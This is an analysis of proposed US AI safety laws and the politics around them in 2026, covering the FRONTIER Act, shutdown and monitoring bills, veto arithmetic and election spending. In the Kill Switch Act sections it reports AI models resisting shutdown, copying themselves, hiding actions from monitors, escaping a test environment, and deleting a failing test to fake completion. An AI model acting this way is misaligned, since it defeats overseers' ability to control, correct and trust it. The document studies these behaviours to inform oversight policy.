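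- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

To justify an order over an escape, the Secretary would therefore have to show that the escape could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale.

The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Taken literally, a risk that exists now qualifies, even if the disaster might be years away. That would give the Secretary very broad power, since a model that could help make a weapon presents a risk from the day it is trained. The company's lawyers would reply that "imminent" must mean something more, and a court might well agree.

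A Secretary who didn't want to act would face little pressure to do so. The bill sets no deadline for answering an assessor's referral, and it requires the Secretary to notify Congress of every order within three days but not to report a refusal. State attorneys general who had signed up for such information could see the referral. But other federal agencies could not restrict the model on the same grounds, because the bill makes this procedure the only one anyone in the federal government can use, including the president. The separate shutdown power in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act might fail for this reason unless its text expressly mentioned the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

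### What the November outline adds on self-improvement

H.R. 9925 covers internal use throughout but never mentions self-improvement. Companies would report on catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, such as a risk of 50 deaths, and doubling the speed of research would not in itself qualify. A company could therefore hand over most of its research to AI and truthfully report every three months that it had found no new catastrophic risk.

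The emergency power has a similar gap. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the named model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal representations. This would stop a company from copying a restricted model's abilities into a new one. But the order would probably not cover a successor trained on other data if the restricted model produced its design and training code, which is the usual picture of recursive self-improvement. The Secretary could add the successor to the order, but only after learning that it existed.

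Trahan's revision would address the first of these gaps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audit. The roundup describes recursive self-improvement as happening "with little human involvement". If the bill used those words as its threshold, it would have the same loophole as Khanna's ban, because a company could point to staff approval. The Whitesides–Harrigan bill would avoid this problem by collecting figures on AI-driven development.

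For the government, an audit under the July bill would also improve on METR's voluntary review at Anthropic. Assessors would have a right to unredacted records, and the Commerce and Justice Departments could demand the full report. The public would gain less, because companies could still redact trade secrets.

Trahan has not yet released the text of the new bill, and some of its details will matter as much as its new subject. The July bill lets each company choose its own assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. To discourage this, the bill would revoke the licence of an assessor that misses serious failures, but Commerce could remove the incentive altogether by assigning assessors once enough of them held licences. Giving assessors permanent desks inside the company would also help, since research methods can change completely between two half-yearly reports. A guaranteed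 hearing before every order would be fairer to companies than the July bill's exception for urgent cases, but a dangerous model would keep running in the meantime, possibly for weeks if the hearing followed the July timetable.

### Why the preemption clause may cost Obernolte's support

The July bill replaced the three-year freeze on state regulation of AI development with a narrower clause that has no end date. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the same three state laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, as examples of what the clause targets. Because the clause says "new," those states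 might be able to argue that it spares existing laws.

The federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but the clause's ban on state duties protects anyone who builds an AI model. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to disclose catastrophic risks, even though the federal law would not require it either.

In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out another gap, this one in the bill's timing. Preemption would begin at once, but the market for assessors would take years to develop. Even if Commerce wrote its licensing rules within the required 180 days and licensed an assessor the next day, companies would then have a year to hire one, and the first report could take another six months. States would therefore be barred from requiring assessments for about two years before any federal assessment had to exist. ARI also objected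 that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but it lacks the June draft's protection for employees who come forward.

The November outline replaces this clause with floor preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. A state law might require incident reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law. The answer might then depend on whether a judge compares the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

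A federal floor would probably remove much of Obernolte's reason for the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, his office promised a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. With a floor, companies would take on the federal duties and still have to follow the strictest state laws. Any simplification would come from removing weaker state laws, which companies find easiest to follow.

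The industry wants a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's assumptions. In September, OpenAI lobbied for mandatory national requirements, which suggests that some companies would accept substantial duties, though perhaps only in return for preemption.

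State officials have mostly fought a different measure, the December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. In return for the laws their states would lose, the July bill would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue companies for violations, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority.

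Safety groups liked the July bill better than the June draft, but many still wanted changes. Nat Purser of AVERI called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, and praised its narrower preemption. AVERI promotes independent AI auditing, so it has an interest in a law that requires audits. The floor would meet ARI's main objection, because stricter state laws would stay in force while Commerce licensed its first assessors.

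Restoring the July clause might keep Obernolte's support but lose that of Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and is drafting his own testing and audit bill that treats them as a floor. Trahan therefore has good reason to prefer a floor in a Democratic House, although a bill without Republican sponsors would be much harder to pass in the Senate and get signed by the president.

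### Where the bill stands

The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

At the start of December, Politico's reporting suggested that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, which would almost certainly require a new bill in the next Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation, but warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

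## Narrower US bills: monitoring self-improvement and requiring shutdown controls

Two House bills from the summer of 2026 each address one of the FRONTIER Act's aims. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) would collect information on AI R&D automation. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require large developers to keep a working way to switch their models off. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a vote on a federal testing programme, while Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have tried to negotiate a broader safety bill.

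### What the monitoring bill would collect

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced their four-page bill in late August. It concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would change what a new agreement has to contain. The developer would have to tell NIST, on request, how far it had used AI to build the model under test. The text gives three examples of what NIST could ask for:

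- a figure that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business;
- an estimate of how much of this AI use had no human review;
- the method behind that estimate.

NIST could request figures like Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D. The estimate of unreviewed work would probably be more useful to lawmakers, but the bill doesn't define "human review", so a company could count approvals as review even if staff gave them without reading anything. Khanna's ban has the same problem.

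NIST would also have to track trends in AI's ability to do AI research, and test for that ability in each evaluation under a new agreement. The bill leaves the design of the test to NIST. NIST could give a model the task of speeding up a script from METR's pilot, without human help, but that would test the kind of work models already do best. To learn whether a model can choose a good research direction, evaluators would have to give it an open question and ask experienced researchers to judge the answer, which takes longer and leaves more room for dispute.

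The timing of the disclosure is a bigger weakness. NIST would learn how a company built a model when testing it before release, but not what the model later did inside the laboratory. If the company never submitted the model for testing, NIST would get no figures under the agreement. Regular company-wide figures would address these gaps better.

A company that declined these terms would break no law. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (Office of Congressman Pat Harrigan, 2026) says the bill would create "no new regulatory mandates" and that working with NIST would stay voluntary. The bill's only prohibition applies to NIST, which could not sign a testing agreement without the disclosure terms. If a developer refused the terms, the government would have to stop testing that developer's new models once any existing agreement ran out, and would lose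 what it now learns about dangerous skills such as hacking. Congress could avoid this by letting NIST waive the terms and report each waiver.

Most large developers would probably accept, though. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in its June blueprint that CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, as part of a package that would also override state laws. Developers also have a reason to stay on good terms with federal evaluators, because in June the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

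The administration could also ask for this information without a new law, since CAISI negotiates its own agreements. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged something similar in a June letter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that he wanted agencies to consider, in any voluntary testing, the risk that AI could improve itself without human intervention. In August he sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent further questions about models that companies had not released. Unlike a letter, though, a statute would set a requirement that a later administration couldn't quietly drop.

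### What the Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) pointed out that developers then had no duty to keep a way to shut off their models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer a model to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the model must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at market cloud prices. If those prices fall, $100 million will buy a larger training run, so the bill would exempt larger runs unless the Department of Homeland Security corrected the threshold in its yearly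 update of the definitions. The bill would not cover a laboratory with no customers, and neither would the FRONTIER Act's main duties.

Within 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. The rules could also include milder steps, such as slowing a model's responses or disabling one capability. The bill doesn't expressly require companies to test these controls. The department should require regular drills, because otherwise a company may not discover that a control is broken until it needs to use it.

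Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, against 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. An earlier bill of Moran's would allow seven, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Kill Switch Act counts four kinds of event as incidents:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
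- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the third requires a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the bill would require companies to report every such case, and the serious incidents could be hard to find among them.

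If the department determines, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident has occurred, it can order any proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, without first giving the company a hearing. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request is considered refused if the department doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force during this time. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no end date for an order. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times the daily revenue of a company just above the threshold, but nobody would go to prison.

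Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to two events, but the bill may not clearly cover either. The first is the Hugging Face breach, which began during an OpenAI evaluation. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that no incident occurred. The Department of Homeland Security would reply that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. Congress could settle this by ending the exemption as soon as a model affects an outside system. The second is the June restriction of Anthropic's models, which the government imposed because of their hacking skills. Skill alone is not an incident under the bill, so the department could not have used the power the bill would give it until one of those models misbehaved.

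### Objections to the shutdown power

The main technical objection is that a capable model may resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. The bill addresses this only in part, by treating interference with a shutdown as an incident, which brings the government in. A company can still switch off only the computers it controls, and no one can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, so a kill switch is most useful before copies spread.

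A shutdown switch can be used early only if someone notices the problem. In the Hugging Face case, several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as responsible, according to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A switch would have been little help during those days, whoever controlled it.

Businesses that rely on a model worry instead that a shutdown could stop their operations without warning. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern soon after the sponsors introduced the bill. The bill does direct the department to consider moving customers to a backup or earlier version of the model, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure.

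The legal dispute is about who should decide whether to halt a model, and Anthropic's draft bill would leave that decision to a judge. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, says the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to halt a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's order would better protect companies against politically motivated shutdowns, but the court might act too slowly in an emergency.

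Lieu replies that the government already shuts models down, and does it badly. In June it had to use an export law "awkwardly", in his office's word, to restrict Anthropic's models. Uncertainty about that power continued into August, when senators asked the administration in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) what standards it applied when restricting a model. A written procedure would be an improvement. But Lieu's bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, doesn't make its procedure the only one, so officials could still use the export law whenever the new rules seemed inconvenient.

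Foreign customers might object too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. A law with that name would make their job harder.

A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would ensure that companies could stop their models but let them decide whether to do so, which would avoid the argument over government power. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that he planned to seek unanimous consent for the bill on 16 September, a procedure that any one senator can block.

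### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Senate talks

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley introduced with Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, requires much more of companies than the monitoring bill because it makes disclosure mandatory. The text on Congress.wiki also requires a plan for stricter oversight later, with recommended standards and licensing requirements based on test results, including results on "automated AI development capabilities".

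In mid-September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They argued in a letter, quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that industry-led evaluations "are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. The latest Senate action listed in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Cruz, who chairs that committee, was negotiating his own bill.

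Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been close to a deal in July. Disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. Klobuchar still promised at the end of July to advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess. By 10 September, sources were saying that the senators might introduce the bill the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

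The senators were by then discussing a "duty of care", a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking such steps. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

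A duty of care would let Congress avoid defining self-improvement. Its weakness is that courts often judge what is "reasonable" partly by what other firms in the same business do. If every frontier developer handed most of its research to AI, each could defend itself by pointing to the others. Cruz had also described the bill's purpose narrowly, writing that it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".

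On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies set out its minimum terms in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026): binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. The last demand was incompatible with the draft that Stan described. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. Cruz, who will no longer chair the committee in the next Congress, told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in that Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

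### Do milder bills attract more support?

A bill that requires little of companies should be easier for both parties to sponsor. With the monitoring bill, for example, each sponsor could emphasize a different feature. Whitesides' office announced it as a way to reduce the risk of superintelligent AI, while Harrigan's stressed that it put no new mandates on American companies.

The sponsor lists only modestly support this idea. In early September, PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* listed one Democrat and one Republican behind the monitoring bill. The Kill Switch Act, with its fines of up to $20 million a day, also had one of each at that point. By late October, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed eleven Democrats and two Republicans. The new sponsors all joined after AI company staff issued public warnings in September, so alarm probably did more than mild drafting to attract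 them. The only new Republican was Anna Paulina Luna of Florida.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act is a better example of trading strict requirements for bipartisan support, since it requires companies to do almost nothing. It would exempt developers from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or agree to delay a dangerous model. Its four lead sponsors are a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber, including Whitesides and Banks. But in August Steptoe listed it only as introduced, and PolicyRisk showed no votes on the monitoring bill or the Kill Switch Act. Milder requirements seem to help a bill find a sponsor from the other party, but they haven't yet led to committee action.

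Burdensome rules can also advance when the harm is easy to see. In June, the House passed a children's online safety package that would impose duties on chatbot companies, according to Steptoe. Lawmakers can point to children whom chatbots have harmed, but not to comparable victims of AI R&D automation.

Monitoring could partly make up for this by giving lawmakers figures to cite. If NIST found that the share of unreviewed AI research had doubled in a year, supporters of audits or licensing would have much better evidence than company blog posts. But Whitesides and Harrigan did not require NIST to report its findings to Congress or the public, so the agency could keep them private. An annual public report, with trade secrets removed, would fix that with little burden on companies. Some Republicans who accepted monitoring because it carried no mandates might withdraw their support, though,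 if they came to see the report as a first step towards one.

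## Votes, veto, money and public opinion in Washington

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but they will still need many Republican votes to enact an AI bill if President Trump vetoes it. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats led 56 to 44 in the Senate and had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three of the 435 House seats unaccounted for.

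### How many Republicans a bill would need

If all members vote and the Democrats vote together, a bill needs four Republican senators for cloture. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats would therefore need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate, and 31 more votes in the House. If Democrats won the last three House seats, they would need 28 more votes there.

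Absences can make a veto override easier but not cloture, because an override takes two-thirds of the senators voting, while cloture takes 60 votes however many turn up. If five Republicans voted with the Democrats and nine others stayed away, 61 votes out of 91 would be enough to override. A Republican who agrees with a bill but fears the president may find it safer to miss the vote.

Four Republican votes look attainable, because five Republican senators (Josh Hawley, John Kennedy, Jim Banks, Ted Cruz and John Thune) have proposed, negotiated or called for an AI safety measure. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice group 80,000 Hours who wants AI development to slow down, adds Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to the list. He thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but he is much less hopeful about 67.

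But these senators want different laws. Kennedy would let companies decide when to shut a model down, while Hawley wants the government to test models. The bill that Cruz and Thune were negotiating would override state laws, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding them if the federal standard is too weak. A version that won Cruz's vote could lose several Democrats, and sponsors would need another Republican to replace each one. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a possible ally, is retiring. He rejected Trump's description of AI danger as a "hoax" and suggested that Congress might write some industry-led standards into law.

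The House appears further from having the votes for an override. Republicans such as Jay Obernolte, Pat Harrigan, Nathaniel Moran and Anna Paulina Luna have sponsored or co-sponsored safety bills, but far fewer than 31 have done so. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors across both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. In November, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of three co-chairs, to help write bills and advise Congress quickly after an AI incident. It has more than two dozen members, but they come from both parties, and joining doesn't commit them to vote for any bill.

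### What Trump has accepted and refused

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that, according to AP's summary, asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use the technology. None of those aims concerns self-improvement or loss of control. In June Trump issued an order that kept the testing of frontier models voluntary, though in the same month his administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models.

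In September he used harsher language, calling the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail the technology needs is a strong and smart president. In the same post he claimed that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, Roll Call reported.

About two weeks later, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and the Associated Press reported in September that the terms also included a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its outside auditor would break no law, and the accord gives no court or agency the power to enforce its terms. It might have some indirect force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies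 that deceive their customers, and a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the terms would risk such a suit. The text also left room for later regulation, which gives Trump a way to change course without disowning the accord.

Trump objects to Congress restricting AI companies, but he has not objected to restricting one himself. He might therefore be more willing to sign a bill that gives his officials discretion, such as a power to issue emergency orders, than one that places fixed duties on companies. The FRONTIER Act does both, but it also limits his other powers over models, which he might dislike. This is a guess, because no AI safety bill has reached his desk.

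Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the March framework. They could, for instance, put incident reporting in the same bill as protections for children and limits on electricity costs. Daniels added that doing this while convincing voters that the bill meets all their concerns may be hard.

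Democrats could also offer to override state AI laws, which Trump has been challenging by executive order, but they probably won't offer much. The law firm WilmerHale considers broad preemption unlikely in the new Congress because Democratic proposals have generally treated federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

Wiblin expects it would take another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, to move Trump or produce the votes to override him. His examples are an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use and one that disables critical infrastructure. Events since July only partly support this theory. The Kill Switch Act gained sponsors after the September warnings, but Trump responded to the alarm first with the "hoax" posts and then with a voluntary accord. A shock may well move Republican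 members of Congress before Trump, because many of them face voters in 2028 and he can't run again.

### Ways round a veto

Congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement or a floor vote. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to ask AI companies how they test models before release, and to question officials about the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The questions about the centre are likely to cover its two changes of name, its recent staffing changes and its independence.

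Hearings on self-improvement could be more useful than they sound. Wiblin proposes that members of Congress ask which models the leading companies are training, how much computing power they use, and what evidence Anthropic has that further recursive self-improvement is safe. A committee could also demand the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The companies might go to court to narrow a subpoena, which would take time. Even if they answered, they would not have to change what they do.

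The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees. Confirmation needs only a simple majority, so 56 Democrats could reject a nominee for a senior Commerce Department post without Republican votes. Wiblin considers this the least important of the routes. It also has a drawback, since an empty post at Commerce would leave fewer people to oversee AI companies.

Must-pass bills offer a better chance of passing rules. Wiblin's first candidate for such a bill is proper funding for CAISSI. The money would pay for more tests, but it wouldn't give the centre the right to inspect a company that refused. Sponsors could also add new duties to the bill. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, for example, is short enough to fit easily into a spending or defence bill.

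A president can veto a must-pass bill. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to repeal a legal protection for internet companies, but Congress overrode him within days. Many Republicans who would not vote to override a veto of an AI bill would do so for a bill that covers military pay.

### The chip controls in the 2026 defence bill

The campaign to restrict AI chip sales to China has used this route. In 2025 Banks tried to add the Gain AI Act to the defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before manufacturers could sell them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

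Supporters tried again with several bills. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2. But the version of the defence bill that the House passed had no comparable provisions, Kasanmascheff (2026) noted in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

Then came a scandal. In late October the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a close relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. She had worked for a data-centre company already suspected of helping to move restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. Lau and colleagues report that the reinstatement added momentum to the chip bills, and that both Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries,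 the House Democratic leader, supported adding restrictions to the final text.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve the plan. Three measures are now due to go into the defence bill:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.
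- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

Eastland's sources said the text had changed little, although negotiators softened one provision to let equipment makers seek permission to service restricted machines in China. Negotiators had not released the final bill by 4 December, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip measures will probably become law.

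Two features of this case would help a rule on self-improvement. The sponsors had texts ready when the scandal broke, and one had already passed a committee by a wide margin, so leaders could move within weeks. Using the defence bill also meant the sponsors did not have to seek separate floor time in each chamber.

But the chip bills had an advantage that safety bills lack. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the main restriction matched his stated policy even though it hurt a company whose chief executive is his ally. Members could also present their vote as a stand against China. A duty to report on AI R&D automation would apply to American companies, and opponents would say that it helps China. The chip measures also needed Scott's approval, so a single committee chair could have kept them out. For rules on frontier models, that chair will probably be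 Cantwell, whom WilmerHale expects to lead the Commerce Committee. Her published framework would require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" and other serious incidents, so she may help pass such a rule if it doesn't preempt state laws.

### What voters think, and how much it affects their votes

In a poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, conducted the interviews between 24 and 28 September. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

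About eight in ten respondents said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. That figure probably overstates support for strict rules, because respondents rated each goal separately without having to choose between them. Most also rated economic growth highly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Wiblin cites a poll that is a better test, in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep safety rules even if they slowed development, but he does not name the pollster.

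Neither party has an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved.

It is harder to tell how much this mattered in November. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported that in post-election polling by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues crucial, while Cygnal's figure appears to count only the main reason for each vote. Exit polls by CBS News (2026) found that the economy, the cost of living and opinions of Trump did most to decide the result.

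The NBC question also mixed two subjects. Crowell & Moring describe it as asking about "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* presents the same percentages as concern about data centres alone. A voter angry about electricity prices would count in the 56% just like a voter who feared superintelligence.

Data centres probably account for a good deal of that figure. Voters chose to restrict them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Opponents of data centres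 were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics, but such a survey can't show that the issue changed anybody's vote.

Congress can respond to anger at data centres without regulating frontier models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would, among other things, protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres. No AI safety bill has had a comparable vote. Members who want to show voters that they have acted on AI may find it easier to pass a bill like this and do nothing more.

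Voters seem willing to accept stricter rules, even if they didn't vote for them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills. A member of Congress who supports regulation therefore probably runs little electoral risk, but may not gain many votes either.

### Campaign money

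Two networks of political committees fought over AI rules in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

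Estimates of spending by AI super PACs differ. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI committees across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, which supplied its own figure. These totals are probably higher because they include state races and other activity that the tracker left out. Either way, the pro-regulation side was not badly outspent, which is unusual in a dispute with an industry. This happened because part of the industry funded that side.

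Reports by Stan and NDTV Profit, along with UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, cover the most revealing races, including two in which a third group, the Guardrails Alliance, spent money opposing candidates.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
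| South Carolina, Senate | Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| California, House | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| Montana, House | Leading the Future spent $590,428 for Aaron Flint; the Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| California, House | The Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez and gave $300,000 to support his challenger | Gomez lost |
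| Florida, governor | Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, then supported state AI rules |

Leading the Future had the higher win rate, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected to Congress, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. This is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election filings that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

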